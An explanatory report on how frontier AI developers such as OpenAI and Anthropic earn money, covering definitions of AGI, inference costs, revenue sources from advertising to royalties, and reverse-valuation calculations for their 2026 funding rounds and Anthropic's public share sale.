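# How developers might profit from artificial general intelligence, and what the profit motive encourages them to do

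## What AGI is and who hopes to profit from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and several of them hope to build AGI. For now they earn money mainly by selling access to their existing models. Investors value some of them at close to a trillion dollars or more, and these valuations depend heavily on future income. It is unclear what a developer that built AGI would sell, or how much of the resulting value it would keep.

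### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for something broader than the "expert systems" of the time. The journalist Brian Merchant tells this history in *AI Generated Business* (2024), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The definition that bears most directly on profit is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

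OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. A copy of its "About" page that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Elsewhere on its website, OpenAI describes "a system that can solve human-level problems". These are different tests. A model that proves new theorems solves human-level problems on any ordinary reading, but it may be no use for running a warehouse or nursing a patient. Even the charter's definition is ambiguous, since "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A model that did every desk job but no manual work might meet one of these standards and fail another.

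The definition of AGI matters mainly because companies have written the term into contracts. The date on which a model qualifies as AGI can determine what each party is owed, and the test they choose may have little to do with intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, reportedly once agreed on a definition based on $100 billion of profit.

Vagueness can also help a company raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that when it is unsettled how a technology will deliver value, investors with different hopes can back the same venture, and its promoters can change how they describe the promise after a disappointment. Makers of a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, can't do this. The argument is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's promoters, so it does not establish that investors would have paid less if AGI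 had been defined more precisely. Still, it is worth checking which definition a developer's plan uses and whether the contracts use the same one.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. A collection of specialised systems that sped up medicine, engineering and farming could be transformative without being general. A system that matched people at most work could also change little for years if it cost more to run than people cost to hire. Revenue depends on the economic effect, while rights under a contract depend on its definition of AGI, so an analyst who treats the two as one event could misjudge the timing of both.

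### How a model costs and earns money

To make a model, a developer trains it on specialised chips, which process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it performs well. The developer pays for training once per model, before the model has any customers, and the cost is the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Salaries and failed experiments add to this cost.

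Engineers use the term "inference" for running a finished model. Every answer takes computing time, so the cost of inference rises with use, unlike in conventional software, where one more user costs the seller very little.

Developers measure use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Businesses that connect their own software to a model typically pay a price per million tokens, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 study by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy. Most other customers pay a monthly or annual subscription for each user. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer brings in half a cent. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task step by step, might use two million tokens on one assignment and bring in $20. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes part of that company's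 growth to customers assigning more steps to agents and using more tokens per task. Under a flat subscription, a heavy user costs the developer more but pays the same price. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's 2025 spending on inference, which is the computing used to run its models.

That last estimate comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a paper published by the research group Epoch AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had both suggested that each model earns back its own development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already building the next one. The paper tests this using everything OpenAI sold between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and running the models (inference) cost about $4 billion.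 That left a gross margin (the share of revenue remaining after the direct cost of serving customers) of around 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for a typical software company. Staff, marketing and administration used up roughly all of the remainder, before OpenAI paid Microsoft its share of revenue.

Development costs then turned the result into a loss. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, more than twice the gross profit of the four months after it. OpenAI had little time to earn the money back, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

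Sevilla and colleagues worked from press reports, and they admit that there is no clean way to assign research spending to a single model. Some of what OpenAI learned in building GPT-5 will also have gone into its successors. But Anthropic's revenue also points to the short life of a model. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), a reading of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer has to keep training new models to hold on to its customers, so a plan that treats training as a one-off expense omits the largest recurring cost in the business.

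### Revenue, margin and valuation in one example

Run-rate revenue is a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12. When a company is growing fast, this can be much higher than what it earned over the past year. For example, a hypothetical developer that bills $100 million in January and adds another $100 million each month would bill $1.2 billion in December. It would have earned $7.8 billion over the year, but its run-rate would be $14.4 billion. Both figures would be accurate, but the second is a projection. OpenAI closed 2025 with a run-rate above $20 billion, having earned about $13.1 billion during the year.

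Suppose the invented developer spent $6 billion on operations that year and $5 billion on new models and equipment. It finishes $3.2 billion short. Its cash margin, the share of revenue left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment, is minus 41%. (A company in this position may well prefer to quote its gross margin, which could be comfortably positive.)

An investor nonetheless pays $10 billion for new shares that make up 5% of the company, which values it at $200 billion. That figure is the price of each new share multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid.

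If the investor wants the company eventually to produce $1 of cash a year for every $20 of valuation, the company must produce $10 billion a year. At a cash margin of 20%, which an investor could plausibly hope for in a mature business, that requires $50 billion of annual revenue, more than six times the company's latest figure. Accounting for the years of waiting would raise the requirement further.

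### The companies involved

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their income from their models. Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Meta and China's Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent belong to much larger companies with other income. Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train large models.

Much of what these companies spend goes to chip makers and cloud companies. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea are among the few firms that can manufacture them. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of this trade as oligopolies with high profit margins, which are very hard for newcomers to enter because a single advanced plant costs tens of billions of dollars. The cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out computing power by the hour. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the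 world cloud market.

Developers that rent computing power have to book it well in advance. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others. To recoup the money, Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions too.

Other businesses build products on the models. MavenAGI, for instance, sells automated customer support that runs on OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft has put OpenAI's models into its Copilot assistants. These firms are the developer's customers, but they become its competitors if it offers the same service.

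The investors include venture capital firms, but some of the largest are also suppliers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 while selling it cloud computing, and Merchant notes that much of this is understood to have been credits for Microsoft's own cloud. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". When one company is supplier, shareholder and sometimes customer, the money it invests can return to it as cloud revenue. An analyst should therefore find out how much of a company's reported sales comes from buyers with no stake in it.

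Outsiders have had little financial information about AI developers. Google and Meta do not report profits separately for their AI research units. Most figures for Anthropic and OpenAI came from leaks and executives' remarks until Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026.

### How AGI came to stand in for a business plan

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later said its leaders concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. In March 2019 they created a company that could take on investors because, according to OpenAI (2019), they needed to spend billions on computing and staff.

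The investors did not have much of a plan to examine. At a public event that spring, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI intended to make money. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," he replied in the recorded interview, which Merchant quotes. He said that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no current plans to make any, and that it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman told them they were welcome to, but that he believed it.

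On this reasoning, nobody needed to say what AGI would sell, because AGI would work that out. OpenAI applied the same thinking to its first large deal, in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, but said this would change its focus, so it would license some "pre-AGI" technology instead. It told Fortune (2019) that it was licensing technology to fund its work on AGI, and that AGI was certain to be worth many times the maximum return the company had promised its investors.

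OpenAI developed a more ordinary business unexpectedly. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without telling its board beforehand, and the chatbot soon had 100 million users. Subscriptions and sales to large companies followed in 2023.

Merchant sees the whole history as marketing. OpenAI centred its charter on AGI shortly after Musk, its best-known backer, left, and emphasised the term again while negotiating with Microsoft. Merchant thinks the company tends to talk about AGI when it needs money or wants to move past a scandal. The dates fit this view, but sincere belief would produce much the same pattern, since people who think AGI will cost billions will naturally mention it when they ask for billions. Merchant accepts that many of those involved believe in what they describe, but holds that the talk serves to sell the product either way.

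The claim that these companies lack a business model has held up less well. Merchant put OpenAI's run-rate revenue in 2024 at $3.4 billion. According to Williams, Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made its first operating profit. Spending has still far exceeded income, and the justification for it has changed less than the revenue. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) grants that it looks weird to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and defends the practice by appealing to a future of universal prosperity.

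### The order of the steps

Someone who has to judge a developer's plans can take the questions in this order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What can a developer be paid for, besides access to its models?
2. How much revenue would justify the price that investors have put on the company?
3. How much of the benefit would the developer keep, once customers, suppliers and rivals have had their share?
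4. Would it earn more by selling its strongest model or by keeping it in-house?
5. Who has a legal claim on the profit, and who controls the company?
6. Do investors hold back projects that could do great harm?
7. How far does the prize, the extra profit for whoever arrives first, speed up development and cut into caution?
8. Do people and companies behave as the models of such a race assume?
9. How could a company or a government limit the returns or share them out?
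10. Which of the answers have good evidence behind them, and which are still open?

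## List what a developer can be paid for

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic earned most of their money by selling access to their models through subscriptions, business seats and metered use. Their deals and public statements point to six other sources of income: advertising, payment per completed result, installation and consulting, licences and royalties, ownership stakes, and products of their own. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) gathered 61 public documents to see how far the two companies had got with these. For each source of income in a developer's plan, an analyst should establish who pays, what the developer has to own or do, what limits the income, and whether any money has arrived.

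### Access sales and personal agents

Consumers, employers and software firms pay for access to a model. The developer needs a model they prefer to the alternatives, and enough computing power to run it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, treats computing power as the main limit. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she points out that OpenAI's computing capacity and its annualised revenue both grew roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2025, to about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion. She believes more capacity would have brought in customers faster. But the two figures would also rise together if OpenAI bought capacity as demand grew, so we can't tell from them whether a shortage of capacity limited revenue.

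Demand seems to have become a limit by late 2026. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

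Usage figures can make access sales look healthier than they are. On Vercel, a cloud platform whose customers use models from many developers, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but Peterson notes that the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Customers can also cut their bills by reusing earlier work or sending easy requests to cheaper models.

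Personal agents, a newer access product, act for a user across email, shops and other accounts, sometimes without a new instruction. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for its more expensive plans in September 2026, and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. The user pays, and the developer needs a reliable model and permission to act in the user's accounts.

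The flat price limits what the developer can earn from such agents. In the earlier example of metered pricing, a single long assignment brought in $20, as much as a month's subscription to Dots. A plan that lists agents as a new line of income should therefore show what customers will pay on top of their existing subscription, or how the developer will keep the cost of heavy use below the fee.

### Advertising

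Advertisers pay the developer to reach its users, who may pay nothing themselves. The developer needs a large audience and a system for selling and placing ads. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and Friar argues for advertising on the grounds that many of them are close to deciding what to buy.

Advertising is the new route with the clearest record of income. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, from tens of thousands of advertisers. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

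The last figure may be unusually high, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for advertisers. An annual run rate of $3 billion is about $8 million a day, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ordinary days will match that. Even if the pace holds, advertising would bring in about $3 a year for each weekly user, compared with $240 from a $20 monthly subscription.

Advertisers will also want evidence that the ads sell things. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. These complaints are early anecdotes, but many of the first advertisers may have been experimenting, so the share that renew is a better guide than the number that have tried the ads.

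### Payment for a completed result

Under outcome pricing, the customer pays only when the AI finishes the job, for instance when it resolves a complaint without human help. Friar proposed this for OpenAI in January 2026, writing that as AI moves into areas such as drug discovery and energy, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created".

She also described OpenAI's existing metered sales as growing in proportion to outcomes. That description is loose, because a customer who buys tokens pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Under outcome pricing, the seller bears the cost of failure. Suppose each attempt costs the seller 20 cents to run and the customer pays $1 for each success. If the AI succeeds in 80% of attempts, the seller spends 25 cents for every dollar it earns, and if the AI succeeds in only 20%, the seller spends the whole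 dollar.

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, argues that the method works only when the software does the job largely by itself and both sides can agree that the software caused the result. Customer service meets these conditions fairly well, but drug discovery meets them poorly because other people must work for years to turn a model's suggestion into an approved medicine.

Firms that build on developers' models already charge this way. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, switched from charging per seat to charging for each successful resolution by its AI, according to Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026), an article written from Intercom's perspective. A developer that rents its model to such a firm still earns only the price of the tokens. To charge for results, the developer would have to sell the finished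 service itself and compete with its own customers.

Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach*, from September 2026, described income from advertising, subscriptions and usage, but did not mention licensing or outcome pricing. OpenAI may have such contracts privately, but her January proposal is not evidence that it does.

### Installation and consulting

Many companies that buy access to a model also need, and pay for, help connecting it to their records and reorganising work around it. The developer has to supply engineers to do this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both set up ventures with private equity firms in May 2026 to sell this help to midsized companies. An Anthropic manager told Axios that customers were getting much less value from AI than it could already provide.

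The new OpenAI Deployment Company places engineers inside customers' businesses, and OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy, to staff it quickly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. Outside investors put in $4 billion, at a valuation of $10 billion before their investment.

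The reported terms affect how much of the profit OpenAI can keep. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, and that OpenAI left this out of its announcement. Quartz (2026), writing before the launch, described the 17.5% as an annual return over five years. Axios did not call it annual, and Peterson declines to read it that way.

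A single return of 17.5% on $4 billion would entitle the investors to $4.7 billion, but a return that compounds every year for five years would entitle them to about $9 billion. Axios had earlier reported, in an article Peterson cites, that OpenAI itself guaranteed the investors' exit after five years. If so, OpenAI could lose money on a disappointing venture but would keep everything above the investors' cap on a very successful one.

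Anthropic's venture has a different structure. It started with $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026). Peterson cites reports that Anthropic holds a minority stake and committed about $300 million, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify its stake. A company with a minority stake normally reports at most its share of the profit, whereas a company that controls a subsidiary normally reports all of the subsidiary's revenue as its own.

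Consulting requires many more staff than software does, which limits the cash it produces. Peterson compares Accenture, a consultancy, with ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions. Accenture kept about 16% of its 2025 revenue as cash after paying for property and equipment, while ServiceNow kept about 35%. A services arm that produced as much cash as Accenture, $10.9 billion, would supply only about 3% of the yearly cash that OpenAI or Anthropic would eventually need in Peterson's main valuation scenario.

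A developer may accept low profits on installing its models because installation leads to more access sales. Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help customers install its models. It presumably hopes to recover the money when those customers use more tokens. Neither venture had published profit figures that would show whether installation makes money by itself.

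### Licences and royalties

A licence lets another company build the developer's model into its own products for an agreed payment. Carpinelli and colleagues give OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as an example, and describe such deals as a less common source of income than subscriptions and metered use. Income from these deals can also fall when the terms change. When the two companies amended their partnership in April 2026, Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, although OpenAI continued to share its revenue with Microsoft.

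A developer could also ask for a share of what its customers discover. In a drug partnership, the drug company might fund the research, pay fixed sums when the drug passes agreed milestones, and later pay a percentage of sales as a royalty. To collect any of this, the developer needs its own patent or a contract that grants it a share, because supplying a useful model does not create such a right.

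Specialised AI companies have made broadly similar agreements. XtalPi, which applies AI to drugs and materials, announced in 2024 that it expected more than $135 million over five years from the Chinese energy company GCL. But GCL would owe these research fees whether or not the work produced a valuable material, so the agreement provides little evidence about the market for royalties.

Peterson's inventory, which runs to early October 2026, lists no disclosed royalty to OpenAI or Anthropic on a customer's discovery. He did not search specifically for routine customer and partnership agreements, so such royalties may exist. Still, a forecast that includes royalties should specify the contract, the percentage and the sales it applies to.

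### Ownership stakes

A developer can instead own part of a business that expects to gain from AI. The developer makes money if the business distributes profits, or if the developer sells its shares for more than they cost. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose companies provide accounting and IT services and plan to use AI in their work. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the stake or how much profit it could expect.

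A minority owner usually can't force a company to pay out its profits, and the owner's share of them is often small compared with the sales figures in an announcement. If a developer held 10% of a services group with $1 billion of sales and $50 million of profit, and the group distributed half the profit, the developer would receive $2.5 million. It might gain much more by selling the stake after AI had made the group more valuable. That gain would arrive only once, so an analyst should not treat it as annual revenue.

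### Products of the developer's own

A developer that makes and sells a medicine, material or machine itself can keep whatever remains after costs. It has to pay for those costs, though, and it needs factories, approvals and distribution as well as a good model. (It could also use its models in-house to trade or do research, which raises the separate question of whether to sell the strongest model at all.)

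Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out, is developing its own drugs. It could eventually earn money by selling them, but first it has to pay for testing and regulatory approval, with no certainty that any will succeed.

Anthropic moved towards this route in April 2026, when it reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup, for about $400 million. People who spoke to the news site TechCrunch confirmed the purchase but not the price. Anthropic now has teams working on enzymes and drug discovery, and it has tested letting AI agents operate laboratory instruments at the drug company Genentech. Peterson found no drug candidate, medicine sales or royalty linked to the purchase. On the public evidence, Anthropic bought research capacity, and any income from it is probably years away.

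### Where OpenAI's claim ended with Ginkgo and Figure

In a project between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 proposed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. In February 2026 the partners reported that they had cut the production cost of one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo then announced a product based on the work, a mix of the ingredients for making proteins this way.

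Ginkgo's customers pay Ginkgo. Neither company has disclosed a royalty or ownership share for OpenAI, though the terms are private and could include one. If they do not, OpenAI was entitled only to whatever it charged for the use of GPT-5, even though the model contributed directly to a product Ginkgo sells. The contract determines what OpenAI can claim, even if the product becomes a great success.

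The robot maker Figure had worked with OpenAI but announced in February 2025 that it would build its own models. It explained that OpenAI had a broad focus, while Figure needed models developed specifically for its robots. Even OpenAI's income from selling access to its models was at risk, because Figure no longer needed them. A royalty on robots that used those models would have ended too, while shares in Figure would have kept their value.

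Peterson attributes the contrast to how the model fitted into each business. Ginkgo could give GPT-5 the defined job of proposing experiments and receiving the results, and leave the model's development to OpenAI. Figure wanted to keep changing the model along with the robot, which is easier with an internal team. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases and partly on Figure's own account, and a robot company has an obvious interest in telling investors that it owns its AI. In practice, an analyst can ask whether a customer could replace the developer's model, and which payments would continue if it did.

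### One drug, paid for in three ways

Suppose a biotechnology company uses 200 billion tokens from a developer's model to find a drug. The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates of normal terms in the drug industry.

Trials take eight years, and the drug has a one in ten chance of reaching the market. If it does, it brings in $1 billion a year in sales for ten years. The company makes $300 million a year in profit and pays all of it to its shareholders. The developer discounts future money at 10% a year, so it values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today.

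If the developer charges $10 per million tokens, it receives $2 million now. If it takes a 3% royalty instead, it receives $30 million a year from the ninth year, provided the drug succeeds. If it takes 5% of the company's shares, its stake falls to 2.5% when the company sells new shares to fund the trials, and it receives $7.5 million a year.

| Form of payment | If the drug fails | If the drug succeeds | Expected value today |
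|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3% royalty | Nothing | $300 million over ten years | $8.6 million |
| Shares, 5% falling to 2.5% | Nothing | $75 million over ten years | $2.1 million |

The royalty payments would be worth about $86 million today if they were certain, so a one in ten chance of them is worth $8.6 million. On these assumptions, the royalty is worth more than the token fees as long as the drug has more than about a 2.3% chance of success. The shares are worth little more than the token fees, mainly because the company had to sell new shares.

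However it charges, the developer also has to pay to run the model, which would cost $1.4 million at the gross margin of about 30% that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in late 2025. A developer that chose the royalty or the shares would lose that money nine times out of ten. A large developer could spread the risk over many drugs, but it would still wait at least eight years for its first royalty payment.

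Shares would also give the developer part of any profit from the company's other drugs, and the developer might be able to sell the shares before the trials end. A royalty is safer in another way, because the company owes it on sales even if it makes no profit. The developer can't simply choose the most lucrative option, because the drug company would have little reason to give up 3% of its sales if a rival's model could do the same work for $2 million.

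### Mistakes in adding up the income

Forecasters can easily mistake a partner's sales for the developer's. In the drug example, counting the full $1 billion a year would overstate the royalty by a factor of more than 33. The same mistake is possible with a planned Japanese venture between OpenAI and SoftBank. Each side would own half, but SoftBank's telecoms company would include the venture in its accounts, so OpenAI's return would be much smaller than the venture's revenue.

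Revenue from selling access can be misleading in a similar way when the sales go through a cloud company. In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces, which took about $351 million in fees. Anthropic recorded the full amount as revenue and the fees as an expense. If it had recorded only what it received, it would have reported about $1.81 billion in revenue from these sales. Two developers' revenues are therefore comparable only if both use the same method.

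Analysts can also count the same cash twice, particularly when a developer sells to a business it owns. If a customer pays the Deployment Company $10 million for a project, and the Deployment Company spends $3 million of that on OpenAI's models, the two companies' separate sales add up to $13 million, but together they have received only $10 million from outside. An analyst valuing OpenAI can make the same mistake by adding the market value of its stake in the Deployment Company to a forecast that already includes the Deployment Company's future cash.

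Announcements often contain large numbers that are not revenue. The $4 billion that investors put into the Deployment Company is capital, on which they expect a return. The purchase of a company such as Coefficient Bio is spending, and a proposal such as Friar's in January has no amount attached. Before recording a figure as revenue, an analyst should look for a signed contract with a price, then for a payment, and then for signs that the customer pays again.

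## Work out the revenue a valuation requires

Reverse valuation starts from a company's price and solves for the future revenue that would justify it. If the company never reaches that revenue, its shareholders will earn a lower return than they wanted. An analyst can compare the required revenue with the company's accounts and the size of its market, which is usually easier than guessing what a fast-growing company is worth.

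The hypothetical $200 billion developer described earlier needed $50 billion of annual revenue, but that figure didn't account for the years its investors would have to wait. Peterson includes the wait, and applies his calculation to the 2026 funding rounds that valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

### The formula

Peterson treats a company as worth the cash it will produce, with later cash counting for less. He adds up ten years of cash, then adds one amount for everything after that:

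```
λP  =  sum, for t = 1 to T, of  R₀ × (R_T / R₀)^(t/T) × m_t / (1 + r)^t
       +  q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Peterson's main case |
|---|---|---|
| `P` | Price of the whole company | $852 billion or $965 billion |
| `λ` | Fraction of the price that the business itself must justify | 1 |
| `R₀` | Annual revenue at the start | $24 billion or $47 billion |
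| `R_T` | Annual revenue in the final year | The unknown |
| `T` | Number of years before the final lump sum | 10 |
| `m_t` | Cash margin in year `t` | Rises in equal steps from −10% to 25% |
| `r` | Discount rate, the yearly return investors want | 15% |
| `g` | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| `q` | Fraction of the value after year ten that the analyst counts | 1 |

In the first line, revenue grows by the same percentage every year. Multiplying each year's revenue by the cash margin gives that year's cash, and dividing that cash by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting gives its value today. The second line gives today's value of all the cash after year ten.

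The factor λ accounts for the part of a company's price that covers its savings. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Someone valuing Anthropic at $1.75 trillion could therefore set λ at about 0.93. Peterson didn't have the figures to make this adjustment properly, so he used the full price and tested a lower one separately.

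### Peterson's results

With a 15% discount rate and a 25% cash margin, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years, and Anthropic's by 41%. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the two companies together would need only $733 billion.

| Assumptions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
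|---|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% discount rate, 40% margin | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% margin | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| 15% and 25%, counting half the value after year ten | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

The discount rate makes the biggest difference. A dollar that arrives in year ten is worth 39 cents today at 10% and 25 cents at 15%. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% has about the same effect as giving that dollar a 64% chance of arriving, so the 15% rate already includes some allowance for failure. An analyst who uses it shouldn't also make a large separate deduction for the chance that the company fails.

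A 40% margin would exceed even ServiceNow's 35%, which falls to about 20% if employees' pay in shares counts as a cost. A developer would have to reach 40% while paying to train new models. The $733 billion figure therefore depends on two generous assumptions.

Peterson found that doubling starting revenue lowers the main requirement by only 2% to 3%, because most of the value comes much later. For developers like these two, the revenue required in year ten is therefore roughly a fixed multiple of the price, about 1.5 on the harsher assumptions and 0.4 on the easier ones.

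### Anthropic at its first-day price

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. They closed at $97.17 that day, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at the same pace. The calculation below uses that valuation and annual revenue, along with Peterson's other assumptions.

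1. Guess the revenue in year ten, say $2.7 trillion. Getting there from $68 billion takes growth of about 44% a year.
2. Multiply each year's revenue by that year's cash margin, which starts at −6.5% in year one and rises by 3.5 percentage points a year.
3. Divide each year's cash by 1.15 for every year of waiting. The ten years add up to about $450 billion.
4. Value the later cash. Year ten produces $675 billion, and multiplying this by 1.02 and dividing by 0.13 gives $5.3 trillion. That is what the business would be worth in year ten. Discounted to today, it comes to about $1.31 trillion.
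5. Compare the total with the price. The guess gives $1.76 trillion, slightly too much, so lower it and repeat.

The required revenue is about $2.69 trillion. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, it falls to about $705 billion, which would take growth of 26% a year.

| Period | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $98 billion | −6.5% | −$6 billion | −$6 billion |
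| Year 5 | $427 billion | 7.5% | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| Year 10 | $2,686 billion | 25% | $671 billion | $166 billion |
| Years 1 to 10 together | | | | $448 billion |
| All years after year 10 | Grows 2% a year | 25% | $685 billion in year 11 | $1,302 billion |

About three quarters of the value comes from after year ten, as in Peterson's calculations. The first five years contribute almost nothing, since revenue is still fairly small and the margin starts below zero. The company produces large amounts of cash only near the end of the decade, and the formula then assumes it will keep doing so forever.

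The cash from years 11 to 16 supplies only about half of the later value, so more than a third of the price depends on cash Anthropic would produce after 2042. That is a demanding assumption for a company that gets more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old. A buyer at the first-day price is in effect betting that the business will be worth $5.3 trillion in ten years, slightly more than Apple, the world's most valuable company, was worth that day.

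The market value depends on which shares are counted. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the same share price as ABC News but reported a much lower total. The two totals imply about 13.4 billion and 18 billion shares. The higher count matches the "fully diluted" basis in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, which includes shares that a company is likely to issue later, such as those for employees with stock options. The lower count presumably leaves these out. The fully diluted value is the better target because the future shareholders will also have a claim on the cash. Using the $1.3 trillion value instead would lower the required revenue to about $2 trillion or $0.5 trillion.

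Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. By the close, the price had fallen enough to reduce the revenue it would need under the harsher assumptions by about $400 billion. An analyst should state the date and share count with any result.

### Anthropic's latest figures

Anthropic's revenue is ahead of the path its valuation requires. Nolan reports that its run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, and it would need $98 billion over the whole of year one. Reuters reported in August that the company forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, while the harsher path requires only about $142 billion in year two. If Anthropic met that forecast, its revenue would still have to grow by about 39% a year for the following eight years on the harsher assumptions, or 17% on the easier ones.

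Growth has slowed, though. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, after rising by 144% the quarter before. Costs rose faster, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to the filing, the main causes were $5 billion of computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

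A loss of this size is compatible with Peterson's path, which begins with a negative margin. The larger uncertainty is whether Anthropic can reach a cash margin of 25% or more while paying for the computing it has ordered. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments.

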